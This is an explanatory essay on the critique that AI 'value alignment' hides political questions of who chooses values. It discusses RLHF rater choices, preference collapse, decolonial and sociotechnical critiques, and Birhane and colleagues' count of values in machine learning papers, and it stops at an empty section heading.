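# The AI ethics critique that "value alignment" hides questions of power

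## What does it mean to say that value alignment hides questions of power?

Value alignment is the project of making AI systems behave in accordance with human values. It covers everyday work, such as training a chatbot to refuse to help with a burglary, and research on how people could keep control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. Some scholars of AI ethics and of technology in society object to the phrase. People do not share a single set of values, and in practice the companies that build AI systems decide which values the systems follow. Who gets to decide, and who gains or loses as a result, is a political question. The critics argue that talk of "aligning AI with human values" depoliticises it by presenting a conflict of interests and power as a technical problem for experts to solve. The papers most often cited for this objection, by Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), Birhane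 and colleagues (2022) and Lazar and Nelson (2023), differ on how much of the alignment project to keep.

### Two questions in one phrase

Much of the debate rests on a distinction between the technical and normative questions of alignment, drawn in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), a paper written at the AI company DeepMind. The technical question is how to make a system reliably follow a given set of values. The normative question is which values it should follow, and who may decide. If a company wants its chatbot to stay neutral on abortion, getting it to do so in every conversation is a technical problem. Better engineering will not settle the normative problems of whether neutrality is the right policy and whether the company should be the one to set it.

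Some researchers hope to solve the technical problem first, then load whatever values people later agree on. Gabriel calls this the "simple thesis" and doubts it. Reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, resembles utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should maximise total happiness. Rights, which forbid certain acts however much happiness they would produce, may be harder to build in. The choice of method may therefore favour some values over others.

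Letting the system learn its values from human behaviour doesn't help either, because somebody still has to decide whose behaviour counts and whether to leave out people who behave badly. Gabriel adds that even if someone found the true morality, reasonable people would still disagree with it, and building it into powerful systems could lead to "forms of domination". He therefore looks for a fair procedure and considers three options: adopting principles that already have support across cultures, such as human rights; adopting principles that people would pick without knowing their own place in society; and combining people's views through voting or other methods.

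Some people in the field have asked who decides, so the critics have to argue that most of the field carried on without an answer. There is some evidence for that. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% named no particular group whose values the system should follow. The 82% is less striking because the reviewers drew their sample from papers citing four well-known works on training models from human preferences. The reviewers also disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether a paper defined values. The 91% bears more directly on the objection, and the reviewers agreed on that measure about 80% of the time. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues,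 2025), a separate review of 172 papers, found that definitions of value alignment were "diverse and often shallow" where papers gave them.

### Why critics treat technology as political

Most of the critics take a sociotechnical approach, which means studying a technology together with the institutions, labour, incentives and power around it. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from a research institute, states the central claim that a technology's safety depends on its design, bureaucracy, human labour, social conventions and power. Critics can take this approach without being hostile to engineering. Valenzuela and Harding's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports that the philosopher Seth Lazar wants deep technical work joined to an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

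The idea is much older than the current AI industry. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that technical objects can have politics, by which he meant "arrangements of power and authority in human associations". One of his cases is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut harvesting costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost. Winner found the case instructive because nobody had plotted this. In his account, research, invention and profit had long reinforced one another in a way that favoured big farms, and the machine fitted the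 pattern.

Winner also separates a society's choice of whether to adopt a technology from its choices about the features of a technology it has already accepted. Alignment techniques belong with the choices about features, because they start from a system that somebody has already decided to build.

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) extend Winner's claim to AI and use it to criticise value alignment. They argue that alignment researchers assume people's preferences already have a definite structure that a machine can discover. This is sometimes reasonable, as when an assistant can learn by observation whether its user likes short answers. In other cases, there is no settled standard to discover. A city that has never debated police use of face recognition has no existing view for a machine to learn, and introducing the system will itself change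 what people come to accept. Dobbe and colleagues call this lack of a settled standard normative indeterminacy, and they think only deliberation can resolve it, with room for dissent throughout development. If people still disagree at the end, "the option of not designing the system should be preserved". In an earlier version of the paper with the same main title, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) go further and argue that developers have a responsibility to take a political stance because staying out of politics favours the status quo.

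### Who chooses during training

These arguments are easier to assess against an actual training method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns from people's ratings to predict which outputs they will prefer, and the main model is trained to produce those outputs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used RLHF at OpenAI to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The model is long out of date, but their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gives an unusually frank account of who made which choice.

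In step one, contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains a language model to imitate those answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a screening test. The contractors wrote most of the prompts, and the rest came from customers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

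In step two, contractors rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses the rankings to fit a reward model, which scores an answer higher the more likely raters are to prefer it. Here the researchers wrote the labelling instructions and ruled on edge cases in a shared chat room. They told raters to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers therefore decided which of these values should take priority when they conflict, which is a normative question.

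In step three, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model, and penalizes it for moving too far from the model from step one. Nobody rates anything for training at this stage, but someone sets the size of the penalty.

Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When the researchers trained reward models on some labelers' preferences and tested them on the others', accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%, so swapping one labeler for another made little difference. But all the labelers came from the same pool, mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia, and had the same instructions.

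A constitution is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train a model's behaviour. In the version that the AI company Anthropic developed, a language model ranks answers according to the principles, and its rankings replace those of human raters. A reward model and further training follow much as before. The decisive choice is now what to write in the constitution. Valenzuela and Harding note that Anthropic's researchers wrote the earlier constitutions without input from the wider population, though the company has since experimented with asking the public. One advantage of a published constitution over a pool of contractors is that outsiders can read it and challenge it.

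### Sixty raters against forty

What happens to a disagreement inside this machinery? Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a contested question, and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. The usual preference model turns the split into rewards, rA and rB, through the formula

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Setting the probability to 0.6 gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. No information has been lost at this point, since anyone can recover the 60/40 split from the gap.

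The loss comes in step three. If the model answers A with probability p, its expected reward is rB + 0.41p. This rises with p, so a model that only maximises reward always answers A, however small the majority for A. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the example of a 51 to 49 split. They call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, adds that it most affects groups with little presence in the preference data.

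The penalty softens this, by an amount that depends on its weight. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting model's odds of answering A by exp(0.41/weight). Take a starting model that gives A and B equally often:

| Weight of the penalty | How often the trained model answers A |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| 0.1 | about 98% |
| 0.5 | about 69% |
| 1 | 60% |

At a weight of 0.1, the disagreement has almost vanished without a vote on how to settle it. Developers include the penalty mainly to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model, but its weight also determines how much of the minority view survives. The result also depends on the starting model. If it had leaned four to one towards B, a weight of 1 would leave A at only 27%, even though most raters preferred A.

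Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a term that rewards the model for spreading its answers, chosen so that the best policy reproduces the raters' split exactly. In tests on two small models, this narrowed the mismatch by 29% and 41%. The method is a technical improvement, but it doesn't settle the normative question. Proportional answers may suit a question of taste, but they look wrong for a question of fact on which 40 raters are mistaken. Where a text affects a minority group, Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the preferences of raters from that group might deserve extra weight. An engineer can implement any of these rules. A developer could also train the model to present both views every time, but someone would first have to decide that the question has two respectable sides.

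The example is simpler than practice. Many disagreements between raters are about style or come from simple mistakes, and are not political. But OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money, so most disagreements would never have entered the data.

### The charge, premise by premise

The critics' charge can now take the form of an argument:

1. An alignment technique needs a target, such as a set of ratings or a list of principles.
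2. People disagree about what the target should be, and they differ in their power to get their way.
3. The phrase "human values" does not say who chooses among them.
4. So the developer chooses by default.
5. While everyone attends to how well the system meets its target, questions of ownership, of labour and of whether to build the system at all leave the agenda.

Hardly anyone disputes that an alignment technique needs a target or that people disagree about what it should be. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives the fullest argument that "human values" is an empty phrase. If it means the preferences everybody shares, almost nothing is left. If it means abstractions such as justice or welfare, people can agree on them, but they are too coarse to train a system on. The premise that the developer then chooses the target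 is close to what Ouyang and colleagues describe, although a developer also answers to its customers and to the law. As with the tomato harvester, the premise does not require a conspiracy.

The claim about the agenda is the contentious one, and it does not follow from the other four. Even if a model matched its raters perfectly, every question about their wages would remain. At the Stanford workshop that Valenzuela and Harding describe, Marie-Therese Png argued that concentrated corporate and political power lets developers draw on cheap labour from the Global South while leaving people there out of the assessment of AI systems. No choice of target for the model would change that. But whether attention to alignment pushes such matters aside is an empirical question about what researchers, journalists and governments do with their time. Someone can accept that developers choose the values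 and still deny that the word "alignment" keeps anyone from talking about wages.

### A weak version and a strong one

Critics draw two conclusions from the argument. The weak one is that the alignment frame is incomplete, because technical work is worth doing but needs institutions that decide on targets and hear complaints. LaCroix takes this view. He wants people to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost, and he describes his account as a complement to existing technical work. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise argues that technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures and never replace them.

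On the strong version of the critique, the value alignment frame serves those who already hold power, and people should drop it. Smart and colleagues make the first of these claims. Citing Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, they say that the narrow technical focus, together with the picture of misaligned AI as a threat to human survival, helps those who build and deploy AI systems evade accountability. As an example of how the label can help a company, they report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to open up its archives because Anthropic claimed that its constitutional method makes them value-aligned, a claim no independent body had evaluated.

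The second half of the strong version needs its own argument. A frame can be useful to powerful companies and still describe a real problem, in which case critics might do better to take it over than to abandon it. Smart and colleagues ask alignment researchers to say what they mean by values, drawing on anthropology and philosophy, rather than abandon the frame. To defend the strong version in full, a critic would have to show that the frame is useful to companies even when researchers define their terms and name whose values they mean, and that some other way of talking about AI would be less useful to them.

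## Do the critics reject alignment or want to widen it?

Few critics attempt that full defence. Of the three papers most often cited for the objection, Birhane and colleagues' is a study of machine learning research in general, and the other two argue for broadening work on alignment or safety. Several harsher critics also keep the word "alignment". They differ over how much of the present technical work to keep, and over whether anyone should be building general-purpose AI systems.

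### Coloniality and the question of whose values

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) has the most radical vocabulary of these papers but is among the mildest on alignment. Two of the three researchers worked at DeepMind, where Gabriel wrote his paper on the technical and normative questions. *Decolonial AI* analyses the AI industry through the history of colonialism. Its main concept is coloniality, meaning patterns of power from colonial rule that persist after it ends. For example, a country can win independence while its universities still teach in the coloniser's language and its economy still depends on selling cheap labour to richer countries. Following the sociologist Aníbal Quijano, the paper traces these patterns through four areas of life: authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge.

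To apply this to AI, Mohamed and colleagues borrow a model of centre and periphery. The centre, or metropole, sets rules and standards. People on the periphery have less say over the rules, though they may contest them. London was the metropole of the British Empire. They suggest that technology corporations are now the metropole, with civil society and consumers on the periphery.

Mohamed and colleagues describe three forms of harm. In algorithmic oppression, automated systems help keep one social group below another, as when software for detecting hate speech labelled the everyday speech of Black and queer people "toxic". In algorithmic exploitation, companies take unfair advantage of people who are often already marginalised. For example, Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tried out its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because those countries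 had weaker data protection laws than Britain. Mohamed and colleagues add that the firm meant to use the tools later in American and British elections, which fits Nigeria better than Kenya, since the Kenyan vote came nine months after the American election of 2016. In algorithmic dispossession, regulatory policy concentrates power, assets or rights in a few hands. Their example is the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows because they did not see their interests represented in it.

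A reader could object to all three cases without mentioning colonies, but Mohamed and colleagues think colonial history helps people ask certain questions early, such as why Cambridge Analytica's conduct drew international attention only after it affected Western democracies.

Mohamed and colleagues' most useful case for thinking about alignment comes from American health care. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that a widely used algorithm for choosing patients for extra medical support rejected Black patients at a higher rate than white ones. The algorithm used patients' health spending to estimate their need, but spending depends on access to care as well as on illness. Mohamed and colleagues blame the health systems that bought such tools for prioritizing value for money over reducing inequality. A system like this can meet its target perfectly and still deny care to people who need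 it.

Mohamed and colleagues discuss value alignment in one paragraph and mention it again in their conclusion. In the paragraph, they start with the technical question, then ask whose values the system represents and "who is empowered to articulate and embed these values", and call for discussion of social safety alongside technical safety. In the conclusion, they list value alignment, with fairness, privacy and interpretability, among the fields in which their programme needs "innovative technical research". They want alignment research to continue and want the people doing it to address who chooses the values, so anyone who cites the paper as a rejection of alignment has misread it.

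Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics for changing the field. The first is critical technical practice, a term from the computer scientist Philip Agre, in which people question their own assumptions while they build AI systems instead of leaving that to a review at the end. The second is reverse tutelage, in which the centre learns from the periphery. For instance, people disadvantaged by a toxicity-scoring tool exposed its faults, and its developers documented improvements in later versions. The third is to strengthen political communities so that people can own AI systems, contest them and reverse their introduction. Mohamed and colleagues name Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning organisation, as groups that already show what this could look like.

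Only the last tactic would change who makes the decisions. A company can question its assumptions and listen to complaints while still making every decision itself. Mohamed and colleagues give little detail on how communities would gain ownership or the power to reverse decisions, and they present the tactics as starting points for further work.

They also admit limits in the theory. The model of centre and periphery can reduce people's lives to "West and the rest", and writers who use it risk telling one grand story of injustice or speaking for the people they mean to defend. They would therefore combine it with economic, psychological and literary approaches. The model already fits less well when companies are the metropole and consumers the periphery, since a software engineer in California and a data labeller in Nairobi may then be on the same side. They also note that data labelling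 can bring economic development and flexible work to the people who do it, as well as very low pay and poor protection.

### From safety to thick alignment

Lazar and Nelson's editorial *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023, is about AI safety as a whole, not only alignment. Data & Society summarises it as arguing that the prevailing technical agenda cannot settle what companies should answer for, or how to govern a technology that may transform society. Lazar calls the alternative sociotechnical AI safety in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, quotes Lazar and Nelson's warning that, without checks, people use digital technologies to gain money and power in ways that damage democracy, social justice and human rights. They say work on the safety of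 advanced AI has to cover risks "to those values, too". As the word "too" indicates, they want to add to the list of risks without removing any, which puts them among the milder critics.

Nelson has also applied this thinking explicitly to alignment. She takes her term, thick alignment, from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who drew on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records that an eyelid closed, while a thick description records that one friend was sharing a joke with another. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson* reports that she told an Oxford audience that alignment is "much too narrow a response" to the challenges of AI. The overview uses the term thin alignment for the technical work of encoding values in AI, which it calls important.

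Nelson defines thick alignment as sociotechnical approaches to analysing AI systems, models and tools. They describe a system in its context, including its uses, incentives, power and meaning, and in doing so "both reflect and constitute human values". By this definition, thick alignment is a way of studying AI systems, whereas alignment in the usual sense is a property that a system has or lacks. A developer therefore could not train a model to be thickly aligned, but the analysis could change what the developer trains it to do.

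Smart and colleagues, who also borrow from Geertz, tried to count how often alignment researchers treat values in this way. They rated the treatment of values as thin in 66% of their 94 papers and thick in 3%. Their raters agreed on this measure only about 53% of the time, so the figures are best treated as rough.

Nelson's main example in the interview *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026) is the companion chatbot. She says developers had aligned these chatbots to some degree, since a range of ordinary inputs produced fairly reliable outputs. People then turned to them for therapy and company, which she says led to self-harm and suicide in some cases. She thinks a thick approach would have anticipated such uses, because they are natural things for people to do. She calls current work "thin alignment", a bare minimum that "wasn't really about alignment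 at all in a way". That is harsher than anything in the overview of her lecture, but her complaint is still that researchers have done too little aligning.

Nelson borrows her remedy from the Human Genome Project, which supported research on its own ethical, legal and social implications. When a Chinese researcher later edited human genes, the international community condemned it almost at once, which she credits to the years of earlier discussion. With chatbots, people are still arguing over whether the product is to blame. Nelson acknowledges that the discussion did not prevent the gene editing. Condemning one scientist is also easier than condemning a product that companies sell to millions.

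Nelson wants the people whom a system affects to take part in decisions about it. She tried this at the White House, where her team spent about a year consulting the public on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a statement of principles. Staff set aside two hours every Tuesday to talk to anyone who asked, and they met rabbis and high-school students as well as people from industry. Officials still chose what went into the document. LaCroix doubts that any such process can be completely legitimate, because differences in power, expertise and information give some participants more influence than others. He also separates conflicts over authority from the technical and normative questions, which he treats as mainly about a system's objectives. A consultation could improve those objectives without changing who controls them.

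Nelson does not expect American lawmakers to force the change. She appeals instead to companies' interest in public trust, since people who distrust AI are slower to adopt it. She also appeals to the bargaining power governments have when they buy AI systems. Critics who think companies' interests cause the problem will find the appeal to trust weak.

### Preferences formed under inequality

Developers who train models on people's ratings assume that the ratings reveal what people value. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, object that historical inequality has shaped the preferences people express. Someone who has only known poor public services, for example, may rate a mediocre answer highly because they expect no better. If so, developers could not fix the problem by asking more people or combining their answers more cleverly, because the model would still learn preferences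 shaped by inequality.

The evidence for this claim is weaker than the argument for it. Zhang and Lu adopt the three harms from Mohamed and colleagues, and their cases include predictive policing, credit scoring and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which risk assessments disproportionately targeted immigrant families. These cases show how unequal conditions can lead to unequal decisions, but none includes a comparison of the preferences of people who grew up under different conditions, which is needed to support the claim.

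Zhang and Lu have better evidence that alignment work can be exploitative. They cite Perrigo's 2023 report in *Time* that OpenAI relied on Kenyan workers, paid less than $2 an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic. Contractors doing this kind of work read violent and disturbing text, while most of the commercial gain goes to others. Still, a mainstream magazine reported this, which counts a little against the fear that talk of alignment keeps labour from being discussed.

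Zhang and Lu call their alternative Relational Pluriversal Alignment. "Pluriversal" means making room for many ways of knowing and valuing, without one universal standard. They distrust versions of this idea that treat "Global South users" or "Indigenous communities" as if each group had one set of preferences, because a well-paid technology worker and a precarious content moderator in the same country may have very different relations to AI. They would give more say to the people most exposed to harm from AI systems. They would also describe people by their working conditions or dependence on a platform instead of a fixed identity, and look for solidarity across borders among people who share the same risks.

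Suppose a company trains a moderation model on the ratings of 100 people, ten of whom speak a dialect that the other ninety find rude. If every rating counts equally, the model will learn to remove the dialect speakers' posts. Zhang and Lu's approach would give the ten a larger say because their posts are the ones removed. But people who receive abuse in that dialect are also exposed, and they may want stricter moderation. Someone still has to decide how to weigh the two kinds of exposure, which is again a normative question. Zhang and Lu offer a critique more than a plan, and they give no rule for such cases.

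Their argument supports part of the strong version of the charge, because they think aggregating preferences risks reproducing global hierarchies while appearing neutral. But they want to change what alignment means rather than abandon it.

### Critics who would build less

Some critics who draw on Marx and Winner attack the idea that AI is escaping human control. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter warned of an out-of-control race, and the institute also called for more public money for alignment research. The critics reply that most of humanity never had this control, because states and companies choose what to build and how fast. They see the alignment problem as real but political,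 and argue that neither better algorithms nor better moral philosophy will solve it. Their remedy is for citizens to take part in decisions about AI, including decisions to refuse it. In San Francisco in 2022, for instance, protesters stopped a plan for armed police robots.

This argument confuses control over whether to release a model with the ability to predict what it will do. A company can have the first without the second, just as a factory owner can choose to install a boiler without knowing whether it will explode. The critics are right that talk of a runaway technology can hide the people who set its pace. That supports the claim that the frame protects the powerful, but it is no reason to drop the technical work.

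In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to the kind of system that companies are trying to align, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be able to do more or less any intellectual task. Jaiswal (2025), summarizing the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains why they consider building AGI inherently unsafe. Engineers test a product against its intended use, but a system meant for every task has no defined use, so nobody can design adequate tests for it. According to the summary, treating AGI as a safety issue also lets companies present themselves as humanity's protectors "while simultaneously creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability". DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, makes the same charge against the language of "benefiting humanity" on its own page, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

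Gebru and Torres use "TESCREAL" as a name for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, that they link to the eugenics movement. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label explains anything. The argument about accountability does not depend on the label, since a company could hide behind talk of safety whatever its founders believed.

Gebru and Torres worry about uses that nobody tested for, much as Nelson does with companion chatbots. Nelson wants developers to foresee more of these uses, while Gebru and Torres want them to stop pursuing AGI and build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

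This argument comes closest to the full strong version, because it offers another way of talking about AI and a reason to think companies would find it less useful. When a system has one stated job, outsiders can check whether it does that job. The health-care algorithm is a good test of the proposal because it was about as narrow as Gebru and Torres could want. Its defined purpose gave researchers something to check it against, but someone had still chosen the wrong target, which shows that narrow systems need values too.

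The case also lacks evidence that talk of safety or alignment has helped a company escape a rule or penalty. The closest evidence comes from Smart and colleagues, who extend the charge from AGI to value alignment and cite the European Parliament's choice of Anthropic's models. They also say that governments have accepted the "value-aligned" label as a sign of legal compliance.

In *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, Tafani rejects the frame outright and thinks people should refuse automated statistical decisions. She argues that talk of fairness and value alignment makes such decisions look repairable, as if biases were isolated faults and engineers could choose moral values and translate them into code. Without AGI, she says, value alignment can only be a "cargo cult", which imitates the outward form of something without the part that makes it work. Smart and colleagues also cite Arvan,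 who argues that alignment is impossible because any finite record of good behaviour is compatible with infinitely many functions that go wrong later.

Both writers give reasons to think that alignment cannot succeed, but this doesn't show that it serves the powerful. Arvan's argument also proves too much, since every prediction from finite evidence faces the same difficulty, including the prediction that a bridge will stand tomorrow. Tafani's argument is more clearly connected with power, because a public office busy making its automated benefits system fairer may never ask whether to have one. But refusal is most practical where a human official can make the decision instead, as with a benefit or a loan. Refusal offers less guidance on a chatbot that people choose to use, because the developer will have built some values into it whether or not anyone calls that alignment.

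## Does machine learning research itself favour the powerful?

Most of the critics so far object to what companies build and sell. Power could also enter earlier, through what researchers choose to work on and what they count as good work. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues looked for it there in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021, final version 2022). Of the three papers that people usually cite for the critique, only theirs is based on a systematic count.

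### What a hundred influential papers value

The team took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, for the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They included papers from a decade apart to avoid mistaking a passing fashion for a lasting value. Six researchers read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by hand. They defined a value as a property that people consider desirable in a given kind of thing, such as speed in an antelope. A claim that a method beats earlier ones, for example, counts towards performance. The team started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier writing, so that they would notice if any appeared, and added other values as they found them.

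"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" identifies 59 values in 100 highly cited machine learning papers. Performance appears in 96% of the papers, generalization (working well on new data or new tasks) in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None of the papers mentions autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

Birhane and colleagues also rated how each paper justified its project. They found that 68% mention no societal need, and another 17% name one without explaining the connection. Only 4% argue for the connection rigorously. Nearly all (98%) do not mention possible harm, including papers on face-swapping and on identifying people in images.

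Some of this silence is easy to excuse, though the silence about face-swapping is much harder to defend. The sample includes theoretical work, such as a proof about when a standard training method finds the best solution, and it is hard to say which societal need a paper like that should cite. The study also does not compare machine learning with any other field, so it cannot show that machine learning is more inward-looking than chemistry or statistics.

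### From high scores to centralised power

These numbers alone don't show that the research favours anyone, since a village clinic wants an accurate model as much as Google does. Birhane and colleagues argue that the way papers define and measure their values centralises power, by helping those who already have it and neglecting the least advantaged.

Take performance. Papers usually measure it as the share of correct predictions, with every case counting equally. Suppose that 90 of every 100 test cases come from a majority group and 10 from a minority, and that two invented models score as follows:

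| | Majority cases | Minority cases | Average over all cases | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 60% | 92.4% | 78% |
| Model B | 92% | 88% | 91.6% | 90% |

A paper that reports only the average over all cases will present model A as the better one. In 1,000 cases with the same mix, A makes 76 mistakes and B makes 84, but 40 of A's mistakes fall on the 100 minority cases, compared with 12 of B's. Model A has the better average whenever the minority makes up less than an eighth of the test set, so whoever assembles the test set strongly influences which model ranks higher. Averaging the two group scores would reverse the result, but that is also a value judgement, because it gives the 100 minority cases the same total weight as the other 900. Fairness researchers have proposed many alternatives to the plain average, but Birhane and colleagues found no discussion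 of them in the 100 papers.

The example shows that the plain average isn't neutral, but not that it favours the powerful. The average works against anyone who is rare in the data, including billionaires. The argument also depends on the claim that people missing from datasets tend to have little power. That is plausible for, say, speakers of a language with little written text online, but someone has to check it case by case.

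Performance is also linked to power more directly, because researchers compete on very large datasets that only some organisations can afford to collect and process. The annotated papers don't discuss whether the people whose photographs are in these datasets agreed to be included.

One argument is that researchers who value generalization will prefer one model for every setting over tools made for particular places and people. That model's developer then decides how to represent everyone's world. Generalizing also means treating new cases like old ones, so a model trained on records of past discrimination may repeat that discrimination.

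Using a resource more efficiently can lead people to use more of it in total, an effect called the Jevons paradox, which Birhane and colleagues apply to machine learning. If a new method halves the cost of training, a company with a large budget can train a model twice the size. Of the papers Birhane and colleagues studied, 84% cite efficiency as a merit, but only 15% of those, or about 13 papers, cite needing few resources. Many papers offer evidence that their method allows larger models or datasets, but none offers evidence that it helps communities with few resources.

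This is the best supported of the three arguments, but it still depends on inferring the effects of methods from the wording of papers. A method that halves the cost of training also lets a university laboratory train a model it could not afford before. Some of the sentences that Birhane and colleagues reprint could come from papers that favoured the powerful or from papers that helped small laboratories. One is praise for an image classifier that uses 8.4 times fewer parameters than its rival and runs 6.1 times faster. Another is a complaint that an earlier method used 450 graphics processors for three or four days. A study of wording cannot show who used the methods after publication, so it cannot settle whether they helped small laboratories.

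### How reliable are the counts?

The team chose influential papers because such papers both reflect and shape what the field admires. This is normal in qualitative research, where the aim is to understand a set of documents in depth, but it means the percentages describe those 100 papers and not machine learning as a whole.

Two team members read 40% of the papers independently, so their judgements can be compared. They agreed on 87% of sentence labels, but this overstates their consistency, because most values are absent from most sentences and two readers will often agree on an absence. Kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was a moderate 0.45 for the values in each paper, 0.60 for the ratings of societal need and 0.79 for the ratings of possible harm. Agreement was also better on which values are most common overall, where another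 measure, Kendall's W, was 0.80 out of 1. The order of the values is therefore more reliable than any single percentage, and the difference between 85% and 84% means little.

A newer and much larger count broadly supports the order. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) searched 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for words that signal ten values. They found that computer vision and other AI subfields stress performance, generalizability and novelty. Fairness and societal implications were also among the ten values, but the paper does not list either as typical of AI. It makes no claim about power. Older fields such as operating systems also stress efficiency and performance, which suggests that engineers in general hold these values and that big AI companies did not introduce them.

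The age of the sample matters more for some findings than for others. Its newest papers date from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. NeurIPS has since required authors to write about the broader impact of their work, so the share of papers that don't mention harm would surely be lower than 98% in a new sample. That drop wouldn't show whether authors discuss harm seriously or only to meet the requirement.

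### Company ties before and after 2019

Birhane and colleagues also recorded who wrote and funded the papers. Between 2008–09 and 2018–19, the share with at least one author from a company rose from 24% to 55%. The share with any corporate tie, through authors or funding, rose from 45% to 79%. Each period includes only about 50 papers, but the increases are far larger than the roughly two percentage points that a single paper adds. Companies are also more prominent among the most cited papers than in the field at large. Ahmed and Wahed, whom the study cites, used an automated count and found company authors on 30% of all ICML papers and 35% of all NeurIPS papers in 2019.

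The share of conference papers with a company author has since fallen. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers published between 2014 and 2024 at five leading conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML. The share with a company author was higher at the end of the decade than at the start, but it had fallen notably from its peak between 2018 and 2021. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) found much the same pattern for papers written jointly by companies and universities at two of those conferences. The recent half of Birhane and colleagues' sample therefore comes from near the peak, so the rise they found doesn't show that the share has kept growing to the present.

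Companies could still publish more papers each year while their share fell, because the number of papers at the five conferences grew tenfold over the decade. Outside the conferences, their share has barely moved. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, sorted AI preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for review, by the authors' employers. Among the papers they could classify, the share with a company tie works out at 38% in 2021 and 35% in 2025. They could not classify about a third of the papers, but they checked 50 of these by hand for each year. Using those checks to estimate the rest gives an overall share of roughly 35% in 2021 and 36% in 2025.

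Companies may also be publishing outside conferences, or not at all. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted how many papers at ten conferences acknowledged company funding. The share rose to 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022, though both figures are lower bounds because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge funding. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies now prefer their own channels, as when OpenAI published its GPT-4 report on its own website. If so, the decline at conferences is a bad sign for anyone worried about power, because outsiders would see less of what companies do. Company-funded papers are cited more than others, with a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none.

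None of this shows that company money changes what researchers value. Birhane and colleagues say only that growing corporate influence is "consistent with" values that centralise power. One test would be whether the values changed as the companies arrived, but they leave comparisons between the two periods to later work. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that the content of joint papers did not differ significantly from that of other papers. An employer also does not determine what a researcher will say. *Decolonial AI* came partly from DeepMind, and Smart and colleagues, who wrote a critical review of the alignment literature, include three people from Google and Google DeepMind. Birhane and colleagues' measure would count both papers as having corporate ties.

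### From machine learning to alignment

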